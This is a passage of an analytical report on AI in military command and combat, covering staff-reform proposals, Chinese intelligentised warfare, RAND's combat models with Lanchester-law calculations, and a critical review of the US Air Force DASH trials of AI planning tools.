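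The evidence does not fully support the warning. A drone that keeps going towards a target its operator has picked is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's own directive, and it does not hunt in the sense of choosing whom to attack. Caine named no source for the survival figure in the remarks Harper quotes, and the effect of software cannot be separated in that figure from the effects of artillery, mines and ordinary piloted drones.

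Still, Caine was telling commanders what to prepare for, and a planning assumption can be sensible before anyone has proved it. Troops who learn to hide from autonomous drones will also be harder for piloted drones to find.

### Proposals to rebuild the staff

If every procedure can be redesigned, the headquarters can be too. In *Artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power*, Annett and Giordano already see a shift of decision-making authority in the 2026 strategy and in the plan to put commercial language models on military networks. Others have designed new staff structures to fit this shift.

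Most reformers target the "Napoleonic" staff, a design about 200 years old. Benjamin Jensen of CSIS argues in Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures that haven’t changed much* (2025) that headquarters grew as air, space and information operations brought more reports to read and decisions to make. He thinks each added officer now contributes less and needs more coordinating. AI agents could take over routine staff work and let a smaller team decide sooner.

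In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a July 2025 report, Jensen and Strohmeyer compare three designs for such a team and judge the Adaptive design the most effective and resilient. They also write that AI cuts decision time from days to minutes and that smaller staffs produce better options faster than large ones. Their summary gives no measurements for any of these claims. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office supported the work, and Matthew Strohmeyer directs "agentic warfare" at the company Scale AI. Both ties are reasons to want the proposal tested by someone with less at stake.

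Jensen and Strohmeyer accept that people must check the agents' advice and take over if the network fails. This limits how far a staff can shrink, because a headquarters that must be able to plan by hand after a cyberattack needs enough trained officers to do so, even if they have little to do on a normal day. Jensen also wants officers to learn how agents work and how to build them. In *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (The Conversation, 2025), he warns that without such reforms, headquarters will keep adding people.

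According to an article in Military Strategy Magazine, plans of this kind rest on the premises that language models are suitable for planning campaigns and that they can handle both the calculations and the art of war. Researchers can test the first premise by giving models planning problems, but the second is harder to test because experts disagree about what a good answer looks like.

Jensen and Strohmeyer mainly want a smaller and faster staff, whereas a European proposal mainly seeks one that is harder to surprise. Jani Liikola and Petteri Blomvall, two officers of the Finnish Border Guard, published *Beyond Linear Planning* in the Journal of Advanced Military Studies in 2025. Writing in a personal capacity, not for Finland or NATO, they criticise NATO's planning processes for assuming that conditions stay the same while staffs work through fixed steps. They would add a multi-agent system,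 a group of AI agents that split up a problem, work on the parts at the same time and coordinate the results. In a planning team of six, two or three members would be AI. The agents would fill different planners' roles, advise the leader on methods and keep producing enemy courses of action, from the likely to the far-fetched.

Their chief example is Crimea. On 27 February 2014 Russian special forces without insignia seized the Crimean parliament, and more than two weeks later Western media still called them gunmen or separatists. Liikola and Blomvall think AI agents might have recognised this as a Russian military operation, though nobody has tested the idea. They define the worst kind of surprise as one that existing concepts cannot explain, but an AI trained on military writing has learned those same concepts. A model could well have included disguised Russian troops in a long list of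 possibilities, and planners would still have had to pick that one out.

The two officers rely mostly on history and theory, but they cite one relevant experiment. Nathan McNeese and colleagues found that teams with an AI member outperformed all-human teams in emergency-response scenarios, in efficiency and shared awareness of the situation. This supports mixed teams in general, but it is weaker support for using them in war, because no opponent in an emergency drill is trying to mislead the AI.

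### "Fighting with Data"

In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph from August, Pfaff (2026) argues that AI changes how people and software divide the mental work in a headquarters more than it changes the pace. In a traditional staff, people collect reports, match them up and build a picture of the situation. With AI, software does much of that, and people spend their time testing interpretations of the picture and deciding how much risk to take.

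He illustrates this with armoured vehicles in a valley. Software flags their formation as odd because it is too spread out for defence and too irregular for attack. Soldiers guess that the formation may be a feint or may be shielding something valuable, such as air defences. They direct the software to look for radio signals and supply trucks that would fit either guess, and the software revises its assessment as reports come in.

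Pfaff's main concern is trust. If software labels an object as a tank, a person can check the image, and over time the staff learns how often the software is right. The staff cannot check a plan this way, because a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful plan may have rested on a false pattern in the data. Pfaff therefore proposes much the same standard as the War College's *From Reliability to Fit*, and divides it into three tests: whether people and machines together make the battlefield easier to understand, form plausible explanations and improve with feedback. On this view, the advantage goes to the side that adapts faster, which may not be the side that decides faster. An office that tracks only cycle times and adoption rates would not see whether its force is adapting faster or only deciding faster.

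Pfaff bases his argument on the philosophy of knowledge, four years of watching the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps experiment with AI-enabled targeting, and an unpublished manuscript by Joseph O'Callaghan. He calls the older staff in his comparison "an intentional straw man", so the contrast explains his idea well but does not measure how much AI improved on the staffs that armies actually had.

### China's intelligentised warfare

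The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, divides its modernisation into three overlapping phases: mechanisation, "informatisation" (networks and precision strikes) and "intelligentisation" (the military use of AI and related technologies). Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of China's Central Military Commission, has called the last phase a "rare opportunity" to overtake rivals. The 2019 defence white paper and the five-year plan that followed endorse the goal. But *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) points out that the PLA has released no official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentised war and deliberately keeps the definition vague.

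Foreign analysts therefore reconstruct the concept from what Chinese officers and academics publish. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021) uses such articles to describe a battlefield dominated by AI and autonomy. In many of the articles that Sam Bresnick read, the writers also expect better sensing, faster decisions, drone swarms and far fewer people at the front. American strategists expect much the same, but this agreement is weak evidence that the predictions are right, because each side studies the other's writing.

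In October 2026, the PLA's newspaper, the PLA Daily, published Zhang Xiaojun and Li Lin's article *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* ("The US military uses the Maven system to drive its intelligent transformation"). Zhang and Li credit Maven with cutting the kill chain to minutes during strikes on Iran. They also write that it makes more errors under jamming and deception, concentrates secret data in one place, and may swamp commanders with information. They cite foreign press reports for Maven's record in Ukraine and unnamed tests for its weaknesses. An American who treats the article as independent proof of Maven's power might therefore be relying on translated Western claims.

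Chinese experts have similar doubts about their own side. Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and found that 59 discussed obstacles. Twenty of the 59 came from people affiliated with the PLA and 16 from the defence industry. The writers worry about keeping networks secure and communications working in a major war, about poor military data and sensors, and about weak standards for testing. Many distrust the AI itself and fear that it could hit friendly troops, kill civilians or start and escalate wars.

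Open criticism can damage a career in China, so Bresnick's figures count recommendations for future work as signs of a present weakness. This may overstate the doubts, although self-censorship has the opposite effect. Some authors may not have known about secret programmes, and all of them wrote before the recent advances in language models. The articles do show that Chinese strategists are not uniformly confident about AI.

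The debate has continued. According to the Takshashila Institution's *What’s so Intelligent About China’s Warfare?* (2026), the PLA scholar Wang Ronghui accepts that working with machines makes forces more efficient but insists that winning takes human initiative and creativity. Bresnick, in *China bets big on military AI*, adds that the PLA's habit of centralised decision-making may keep it from benefiting much from decision-support systems.

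How much AI the PLA has adopted is unclear. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* concludes that outsiders lack the access to measure it, and that PLA researchers themselves place AI-enabled command in the distant future. Procurement records suggest a faster pace. Shimabukuro (2026), in an AI-assisted summary, reports that Bresnick and two colleagues found more than 9,000 AI-related PLA requests for proposals and nearly 3,000 contract awards from 2023 and 2024, and concluded that the strategy was beginning to work. These records show what the PLA wants and pays for, but not whether units use the products well.

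### Signs of changed practice

The clearest American changes are in organisation. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone* that on 30 September Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous and robotic systems. He aims to establish it by 1 October 2027, but Congress must pass legislation first. The military departments are also phasing in new job specialties for autonomous warfare. These changes matter because they shape whom the services recruit, train and promote, but they are too new to have produced results.

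The Army has also expanded its Ivy Sting series of exercises. According to Pfaff, the series began with one networked firing system linked to one command node and has grown to three systems and six nodes. These counts measure progress in connecting equipment, not whether commanders made better decisions.

Pfaff cites a 2024 CSET report on the XVIII Airborne Corps, whose fire support element used AI and 20 people to do work that had taken significantly more people during the Iraq War. This is the best evidence here that a headquarters can do the same work with fewer people. But it concerns one section of one corps, and it compares experiments with a war fought years earlier, when much else about the work was different.

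Planning doctrine has changed less. The 2026 strategy directs commanders to build AI into planning, tactics and exercises, but it does not require smaller staffs or a new format for orders. Soldiers still learn the seven-step planning process from 1997. In the 2026 CSIS paper on autonomy, Bondar and Mande were still urging the Pentagon to bring AI-enabled kill chains into doctrine, tactics and training.

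## What combat models say about numbers, concealment and central control

Official strategies assume that AI will change who wins battles, but they seldom explain why in a form that others can check, as combat modellers do. The broadest attempt to do so for AI is *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), published by RAND, an American research organisation that works largely for the US government. It divides warfare into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence.

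The combat models assume that the opponents are peers, that the war takes place in the next 10 to 20 years, and that AI has become good enough that human thinking no longer limits what a force can do. A headquarters in such a war could read every report and work out every plan in time. These assumptions set aside the dispute over whether machines can match a commander's judgment, leaving the narrower question of what else would limit an army. The results may not apply to less reliable software or to wars against weak opponents.

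Burdette and colleagues call their assessment preliminary. They advise the United States to look for ways to use AI for mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience.

### Cheap and accurate weapons

For decades the Pentagon has bought small numbers of very capable weapons, such as the F-35 fighter at about $80 million each. The political scientist Michael Horowitz coined the phrase "precise mass" for the alternative, which is to buy large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons. One-way attack drones make this possible because they now deliver accuracy that only expensive cruise missiles used to offer. In a discussion published as ChinaTalk's *Trump's Pivot to Putin*, Horowitz said that quantity "generally sets the odds" in war, though he allowed that smaller, better-trained armies can be exceptions.

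Replacing the pilot with software can make aircraft cheaper. CSIS's *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* notes that designers of autonomous aircraft can leave out life support, flight controls, displays and escape systems. Such aircraft also don't need pilots who fly every week to stay in practice. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the RAND team suggests that a force could store the aircraft for years, like missiles, and test them occasionally. The team estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter roughly like the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would.

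Cost estimates of this kind can be badly wrong. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law*, a study of rising fighter prices, reports that a NASA cost model put the development of the Falcon 9 rocket at $3.977 billion, more than ten times what SpaceX spent. CSIS takes this as a sign that official models leave out cheaper ways of building things. Estimates can also prove too low if a buyer keeps adding sensors and armour to a cheap drone, which the RAND team warns against.

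### Lanchester's square law

Whether many cheap aircraft beat a few good ones depends on how losses grow with numbers. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, proposed equations for this during the First World War. Let A be the number of aircraft on one side and B the number on the other. Each A aircraft can destroy *a* enemies per hour, and each B aircraft can destroy *b*. If every aircraft can always find a target and fire at it, a side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting:

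dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Dividing dB/dt by dA/dt removes time and gives dB/dA = aA/(bB), which rearranges to bB dB = aA dA. Integrating from the starting numbers, A₀ and B₀, to any later moment gives the square law:

b(B₀² − B²) = a(A₀² − A²)

A side's fighting strength is therefore its lethality multiplied by the square of its numbers. A force with a third as many aircraft as its opponent needs each one to be nine times as lethal to be equally strong.

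In the example that ScienceBlog takes from the RAND report, 300 high-quality aircraft, each nine times as lethal as its opponents, fight 950 cheap ones. The 300 have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the 950 have a strength of 950², or 902,500. When all 300 have been destroyed, the cheap force has a remaining strength of 92,500, the square root of which gives about 304 surviving aircraft.

ScienceBlog says each of the 300 aircraft can kill nine for every one lost, which confuses lethality with the exchange ratio. Lethality compares how fast a single aircraft from each side destroys enemies, while the exchange ratio compares the two sides' total losses. In this battle the cheap side loses 646 aircraft and the other side loses 300, an exchange ratio of only about two to one, because the 300 face so many opponents at once.

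The cheaper swarm wins by a thin margin, although ScienceBlog also writes that it wins "every time". If the cheap side brought 850 aircraft instead of 950, the 300 would win and keep about 99. To win, the 950 must also arrive at the same place at the same time, which requires a person or program to coordinate them. If they came in two equal waves, the 300 would beat the first wave with about 255 left and the second with about 200 left.

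### The linear law and the cost of each side

Lanchester had another law for fights in which a side cannot concentrate its fire. One case is a series of duels, as when men fight hand to hand in a narrow pass and the ranks behind can only wait. The other is fire at hidden opponents. A battery that shells a wood without seeing the troops inside will hit more of them if more are there, so losses depend on the number of targets as well as the number of shooters:

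dA/dt = −bAB

dB/dt = −aAB

The same division now gives dB/dA = a/b, so the exchange ratio stays constant. The 300 lose one aircraft for every nine they destroy, so they lose about 106 in destroying all 950 and win with 194 left. ScienceBlog's description of the 300 fits this law, but its conclusion is false under it.

At a price ratio of 4.7 to 1, the 950 cheap aircraft cost as much as 202 expensive ones. Under the square law, the side with the cheap aircraft therefore wins while spending about a third less than its opponent. For the price of the opponent's 300 aircraft, it could buy 1,410 cheap ones.

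| | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of fighting | Aimed fire at targets everyone can see | Separate duels, or fire at hidden targets |
| Cheap aircraft needed to match the 300 | 900 | 2,700 |
| 300 meet 950 | The 950 win, with 304 left | The 300 win, with 194 left |
| 300 meet 1,410 (equal spending) | The 1,410 win, with 1,085 left | The 300 win, with 143 left |
| Price ratio at which equal budgets draw | 3 to 1 | 9 to 1 |

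RAND's price ratio of 4.7 lies between the two thresholds in the last row, so the case for cheap mass in this example depends mainly on which law describes the fighting. Real air combat probably falls between the two laws. Long-range missiles let many aircraft fire at the same target, as the square law requires, but jamming and stealth will leave many of them with nothing to shoot at.

Neither law accounts for a failure that hits a whole force at once. If all 950 aircraft run the same software, an intruder who finds one flaw may ground them all. The RAND team is fairly optimistic about this risk. An attacker today needs only one weakness in millions of lines of code, and AI tools that write cleaner code would leave fewer weaknesses to find. But the team adds that the AI systems themselves are a new target for intruders.

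### Two days in 1945

The nine-to-one ratio comes from two days of air combat near the end of the Second World War. Burdette and colleagues use it for the Messerschmitt 262, the first jet fighter in service, against the propeller-driven American P-51 Mustang. They think it is probably close to the best that any side can achieve against a capable peer. If so, three times the numbers would always be enough under the square law.

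In *The Messerschmitt 262 Jet Fighter*, the historian Alfred Price gives counts for large jet actions on two days that spring, probably the days in question. On 18 March, 37 jets took off and 28 went into action. They shot down eight heavy bombers and lost two jets. On 10 April, 55 jets took off against more than two thousand American bombers and escorts. They claimed 17 aircraft, which American records broadly support, and lost 27 jets. Over the two days, the jets destroyed 25 aircraft and lost 29.

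A jet could still have been much more lethal than a Mustang, because the Americans had so many more aircraft. But the size of the advantage depends on how many American aircraft are counted as having fought. On 10 April each jet destroyed an average of 0.31 aircraft. If all two thousand American aircraft took part, each destroyed an average of 0.0135 jets, and a jet was about 23 times as lethal. If only 200 were close enough to fight, a jet was 2.3 times as lethal. A jet would have been nine times as lethal if about 790 had fought.

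The ratio of victories to losses also depends on which days are counted. On 31 March, their best day, the jets shot down 16 aircraft and lost four. On 9 February, one jet unit lost six and damaged only one bomber. Air & Space Forces Magazine credits the Me 262 with 502 victories against 102 losses for the whole war, nearly five to one, but pilots often overstated their victories. On 18 March they claimed 13 aircraft, five more than Price could confirm.

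These figures also reflect more than the quality of the aircraft. The jets were mostly attacking bombers, while the Mustangs hunted the jets, often as they slowed to land. Some German pilots had only about a hundred hours of flying time, and the jets' engines had a nominal life of 25 hours. Germany in April 1945 was hardly a peer of the United States, and a well-supported force with a similar technical lead might have done much better.

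But the argument for mass can hold even if the estimated lethality ratio is far off. With equal budgets and a price ratio of 4.7, the side with the cheaper aircraft wins under the square law unless the better aircraft is more than about 22 times (4.7 squared) as lethal. Uncertainty about which law applies weakens RAND's conclusion more than uncertainty about the Me 262 does.

According to Price's history, the Luftwaffe had accepted more than 1,200 of the jets by the end of April 1945, but its front-line units never held more than about 180 and never flew more than 58 fighter sorties in a day. Like the jets, drones need fuel, launch sites, spare parts and transport. A force that relies on numbers may have 950 drones in storage but be able to launch only a fraction of them on the day of the battle.

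### Sensor fusion and decoys

The square law assumes that both sides can see their targets, so the value of numbers depends on how well each side hides. If neither side can find the other, the fight comes closer to following the linear law, and quality counts for more. If one side is hidden and the other is in the open, as in an ambush, a small force can do disproportionate damage.

AI helps the finder mainly through sensor fusion, which combines reports from different kinds of sensor into one picture. A radar may detect an object the size of a truck, an infrared camera may show that its engine is warm, and a receiver may pick up a signal that missile crews use. Each report is ambiguous, but together they suggest a launcher. RAND's *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, commissioned by the US Air Force, examines how to do this across several kinds of intelligence. Scharre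 expects AI to make forces harder to hide and the battlefield more lethal, so he expects camouflage and decoys to become more valuable.

People have predicted a transparent battlefield before. According to *The Illusion of Transparency*, the Italian theorist Giulio Douhet forecast more than a hundred years ago that air power would end covert movement. His error is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that today's predictions are wrong, because nobody in his day could have examined every photograph even if aircraft had covered all the ground.

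Peter Layton, an Australian defence analyst, sums up AI's usefulness in the short to medium term as "find and fool". In *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, he argues that machine learning is faster and better than people at picking objects out of a cluttered background, but that an enemy can fool it. A force should therefore use AI to find the enemy and assume that the enemy's AI can be misled. He offers his concepts for sea, land and air operations as tentative ideas to stimulate thinking.

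Decoys work because even accurate targeting software mistakes some of them for real weapons. Suppose an army hides 10 launchers among 190 decoys, and the enemy's software flags 95 percent of the launchers and 5 percent of the decoys. It will flag about ten of each, so half of the enemy's missiles will hit decoys. If the army puts out 990 decoys, the software will flag about 50 of them, and more than 80 percent of the missiles will hit decoys, even though the software is just as accurate.

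Sensor fusion can restore the advantage. If a second sensor makes the same rate of errors independently of the first, and the attacker fires only when both agree, the software flags about nine launchers and only two or three of the 990 decoys. This result depends on the errors being independent. A decoy with a heater, a radar reflector and a radio transmitter will fool heat, radar and radio sensors together, so adding sensors achieves little against it.

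### Fog-of-war machines

Software could coordinate such tricks across a whole front. Edward Geist, one of the seven RAND authors, has called such programs "fog of war machines". The idea appears in RAND's *Military Deception* (2019), an essay first published by War on the Rocks. Such a machine would plan deception automatically. In ScienceBlog's account, it would direct swarms of physical and electronic decoys, send false radio traffic, move troops while no satellite is overhead and let the enemy glimpse some real units when this adds to the confusion. Past deceptions, such as the phantom armies before D-Day, often depended on talented amateurs. A program could try to maximise the enemy's confusion within a budget at every hour of a campaign.

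One proposed way to defeat software that detects forgeries is for a force to add the telltale flaws of a forgery to its own genuine signals, according to the version of the essay on War on the Rocks. Such software learns which small differences to look for by comparing genuine and forged examples, and the added flaws leave the enemy with no clean examples. A detector trained on the altered signals will tend to reject real signals or accept false ones.

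The finder can investigate ambiguous data, however, by sending a cheap drone to look at a suspected launcher from close range or jamming a radio to see how the crew reacts. Each check forces the hider to build a more convincing decoy, which may cost nearly as much as the missile it is meant to attract. Hiding also burdens the hider's own side, whose units must know which columns are false without revealing it to the enemy.

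Nobody has yet shown whether AI does more to help forces deceive or to help them detect deception. New America's study of deception in the war in Ukraine lists AI among six technologies that create both opportunities and difficulties for deceivers. If deception spreads, staffs will need displays that show uncertainty instead of presenting every flagged object as fact. The foreword to Pfaff's monograph calls for systems that "expose uncertainty" for a similar reason.

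### What NP-hardness proves

The RAND team supports its case for hiders mathematically, by noting that sensor fusion is "NP-hard". In computer science, this means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solution a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows a method that solves NP-hard problems exactly without the computing time exploding as the problems grow, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, though they have not proved it.

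A standard problem in sensor fusion is working out which reports from different sensors refer to the same object. If two sensors each report ten vehicles, there are 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1, or about 3.6 million, possible matchings, but a well-known algorithm finds the best one quickly. With three sensors there are about 13 trillion, and no known method finds the best one quickly in every case. The number grows extremely fast as vehicles or sensors are added.

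Fusion is NP-hard, so no known program is guaranteed to find the best answer to every large fusion problem in a reasonable time. Fusion may still work in practice, because NP-hardness concerns exact answers in the worst cases, while a battery commander needs only a good enough answer in an ordinary case. Parcel companies, for example, find good delivery routes every morning, even though finding the shortest route is NP-hard too. Most vehicles are also far enough apart that only a few matchings make sense, so a program can ignore the rest.

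A hider could try to create the worst cases by bunching decoys and making their tracks cross. But finding the most confusing arrangement may also be a hard mathematical problem, so the difficulty can slow both sides.

The RAND team has a better argument, which is that even a superintelligent machine cannot analyse information it does not have. If a decoy and a launcher look identical to every sensor in range, no calculation can tell them apart, even with a fast method for solving every NP-hard problem. How often this happens depends on paint, heaters, radios and sensors, and engineers have to find out by experiment.

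### Central or local command

If software can bring 950 aircraft together and tell decoys from real targets, there is a case for using it to run the battle from one headquarters. Central control avoids waste because a headquarters that sees the whole theatre can send scarce missiles where they matter most, while two units working alone may fire at the same launcher and let another target escape. Software would also lift the old limit on how many units one person can direct.

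Jensen and Strohmeyer warn that China plans to disrupt American decision networks with cyberattacks, jamming and long-range strikes, which makes large central staffs vulnerable. A force that needs instructions from one place stops working when the link fails. Local control reduces this risk because a small unit with its own software can do some of the analysis on the spot.

In the US Army War College's *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, Matei and Reed give the example of a soldier named Shevchenko. A program detects heat signatures in a ravine, infers from supply patterns that an artillery unit may be gathering there, and gives Shevchenko only the information the mission requires. Shevchenko requests a strike through the targeting software while analysts at headquarters are still studying the wider situation. Matei and Reed present this filtering as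 an advantage because it spares the soldier from too much data. However, it also means that Shevchenko cannot easily tell whether the program left out something important, such as signs of a decoy.

Burdette and colleagues expect neither extreme to prevail. They think mission command will survive because commanders are limited by a lack of information, which more computing power does not fix. Forward units and headquarters each know things the other does not. A platoon may know that the road ahead has turned to mud, while headquarters knows that the fuel convoy is late. AI helps each make better use of what it knows, but it does not give either one everything the other knows. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument in 1945, that central planners could never gather all the scattered knowledge a market depends on.

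The argument for local command is strong where communication links are poor or where local knowledge is hard to put into a report, such as a sergeant's sense that a village has gone quiet. It is weaker for a force made up mostly of drones, because all of a drone's information is already data and can be sent to headquarters if the drone can transmit freely. The argument therefore depends partly on the enemy's ability to jam, and better communications would weaken it. Mission command may also survive higher up the chain while the machines at the bottom get exact orders.

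Politics and habit also affect how much an army delegates. In *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future...*, Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026) find from Chinese military writing that the PLA recognises that future war will place growing demands on human decision-makers, which is a reason to delegate, but has not yet decided whether to adopt mission command. An army that distrusts its junior officers could use the same software to supervise them more closely.

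### Measurements that would test the models

Researchers could test which of Lanchester's laws fits drone combat by holding the number of shooters fixed on a test range and doubling the number of targets. The square law fits if the shooters destroy as many targets per hour as before, and the linear law for hidden targets fits if they destroy twice as many. The researchers would also have to record which aircraft were in range and able to fire, because the Me 262's ratio depends on that count. Repeating the trial with jamming and decoys would show how quickly the results shift from one law to the other.

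A test of hiding against finding needs an opponent who adapts. The useful measures are the share of shots that hit decoys, the cost of those decoys compared with that of the missiles fired at them, and how both change after each side has seen the other's methods. *The Hunt Wargame Series*, from the American research organisation CNA, already sets players against each other as hiders and finders, but its designers built it to train officers. A game can show how people choose to hide, but its results also depend on the chances of detection written into its rules, which have to come from tests with real sensors.

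To test command arrangements, a force could carry out the same mission several times with decisions made centrally, locally or in the mix RAND expects, first with good communications links and then with bad ones. Observers would record each time a local leader departed from the plan recommended by headquarters' software, whether the departure led to a better result, and whether headquarters had the data that prompted it. If headquarters usually had that data, then information was not the real constraint, and RAND's main reason for expecting mission command to survive would be wrong.

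## Air force trials of AI planning aids

Combat models rely on the assumption that software can plan well enough for a force to act on its plans. The US Air Force has been testing part of that assumption since April 2025 in a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). DASH is the closest thing to a controlled comparison of staffs with and without AI, because military crews face similar problems in both conditions and the Air Force scores their answers. But the Air Force's press releases and its officers' interviews don't give sample sizes or scoring rules.

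Each trial runs for about two weeks at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. Software teams, most of them from private companies, write tools for one kind of decision and test them with air battle managers, who direct aircraft from a control room or a radar plane. The Air Force picks the decision from its Transformational Model, which breaks command and control into steps.

### DASH 1: choosing an action

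The first round, in April 2025, tested software for deciding what to do about something on the battlefield, such as whether to strike, rescue or resupply it. Four companies and a military coding team built the tools, and American and Canadian battle managers used them. The Air Force's own account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), describes two phases. The crews first fought a simulated battle with their usual tools to set a baseline. They then fought a second, similar battle with the new software, and assessors compared speed and accuracy.

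Colonel Christopher Cannon, who then led the team behind DASH, said average decision time fell by a factor of seven. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as people did alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate.

The order of the runs weakens the result. According to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, the same mixed staff worked unaided first and with AI second, so it had already practised on one scenario when it got the tools. Starting half the crews with the software would have separated the effects of practice and AI. Practice may account for some of the seven-fold gain in speed, but probably not all of it. That gain is for people working with the software, while the counts of problems and solutions are for the software's own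 output. The Air Force has not published how much of that output the crews would have used.

### DASH 2: matching weapons to targets

In July 2025, six companies and a military team built tools to choose the best available weapon for a target that someone had already identified. The Air Force compared crews with and without the tools on speed, quantity and quality. Officials reported in the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) that the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds, generated 30 times more options than people did and was about as accurate as they were. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

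In a different comparison, Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team behind DASH, told reporters that the software took about 8 seconds to produce ten options, while the crew took 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) converts these figures to rates of 1.25 options a second and one option every 5.3 minutes, a 400-fold difference.

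These figures cannot all measure the same thing. At Claude's rate, a crew would write about 11 options in an hour, and 6,000 is more than 500 times that. The official figure of 30 may be an average across all the tools or a count of options per problem.

Claude was also less positive about quality. Some of the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable", he said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He gave the example of choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud that would obscure its view. This is consistent with the official statement that the machine was about as accurate as people, if people made about as many mistakes.

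Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks. The Department of War also reported that changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. That estimate was made afterward, and only new problems could confirm it. Developers can quickly add a rule about cloud once someone has noticed the mistake, but identifying other missing rules is harder.

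### DASH 3: whole courses of action

The third round, in September 2025, was harder. Six companies and a military team built software to generate full courses of action, which for a bomber raid might include the route, refuelling, jamming and attacks on air defences. American, Canadian and British operators worked on similar problems by hand. The problems included routine ones, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft from a damaged base, and unusual ones, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

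The Air Force measured the share of options that were "viable and tactically valid". In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley (2026) reports that 97 percent of the best system's options met this standard, compared with 48 percent of those produced by people. The system took less than a minute, while people typically took around 19 minutes.

Colonel John Ohlund, who by then directed the DASH team, qualified the comparison in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. He had deliberately put the operators under a lot of pressure, giving them unfamiliar problems and one hour to work on them. Most knew air operations but not other kinds of operations, and one enlisted airman with two years' training had no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone, including the software teams, received about 20 pages of guidance and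 weapons data. Under stress, people forgot parts of this material that the best software retained.

The company whose program scored 97 percent had also reworked the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for it. The score therefore depended partly on human work done beforehand, which a headquarters at war would have to repeat whenever the data changed. The 48 percent came from a mixed group working outside its specialism. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* confirms that the Air Force rotated junior and senior operators through the positions. Experienced joint planners would probably have scored higher. The comparison is still useful because tired people in wartime do face problems they have not trained for.

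Comparing the best system with typical people exaggerates the gap. Suppose all seven teams had equally good tools that produced a viable answer 85 percent of the time, and each tool answered 20 problems. The luckiest tool would score about 95 percent on average. Such luck could account for perhaps ten points of the 49-point gap.

The missing sample sizes matter less than the missing scoring rules. A score that rounds to 97 percent requires at least 29 options, and one that rounds to 48 percent requires at least 21. Even if the people's score rested on only 21 options, its margin of error would be about 20 points either way, and the best system would still be clearly ahead. Without the scoring rules, however, it is unclear what "viable" meant. If it meant mainly that an option respected fuel limits, distances and weapon ranges, the test favoured software, which calculates such things without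 slips. The 97 percent score is far more impressive if "viable" also meant that an experienced commander would have chosen the option.

Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the participants, said that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on. Her remark suggests that an option could count as viable while still needing work, though she may have used one of the weaker tools.

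DASH 3 also did not show whether developers had fixed the fault that Claude described. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff added its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed or a flight was late. A program can handle a closed airfield by removing it from a list, but to avoid the mistake in DASH 2 it would have to work out how cloud affects a particular sensor.

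The DASH team runs the trials, announces the results and is responsible for bringing such tools into service, so it has an interest in reporting good results. Ohlund nevertheless acknowledged that none of the tools was ready for planning staffs to use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can execute. A research unit, the 711th Human Performance Wing, collected data on performance and workload in DASH 2. A full technical report on such data would resolve most of the questions about scoring.

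### MASH and the July 2026 round

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three tasks in a trial called MASH. Six companies and the squadron's own programmers took part. Air Force battle managers operated the software, joined for the first time by Space Force personnel. One program proposed actions, a second matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and a third added the supporting aircraft and timing. Each run used programs from three different teams, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them (DefenseScoop, *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

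Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was "ongoing" and that early trends matched the previous rounds. The only figures come from one participant, Captain Adam Sochia, quoted in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. He said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, but completed five or six in that time with the tool. By then the team had practised for a week, while programmers sitting behind the operators altered the tools to suit them.

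Even so, his estimate is informative because it covers people using several linked tools. He estimated a five- or six-fold gain, far below the 400-fold gain in DASH 2 for generating options alone. The tasks differed, but a drop of this kind is expected from the arithmetic of the whole planning cycle.

Linking programs also compounds their errors. If each of the 13 steps were right 97 percent of the time, independently of the others, and nobody corrected mistakes between steps, only about 67 percent of plans would be free of mistakes.

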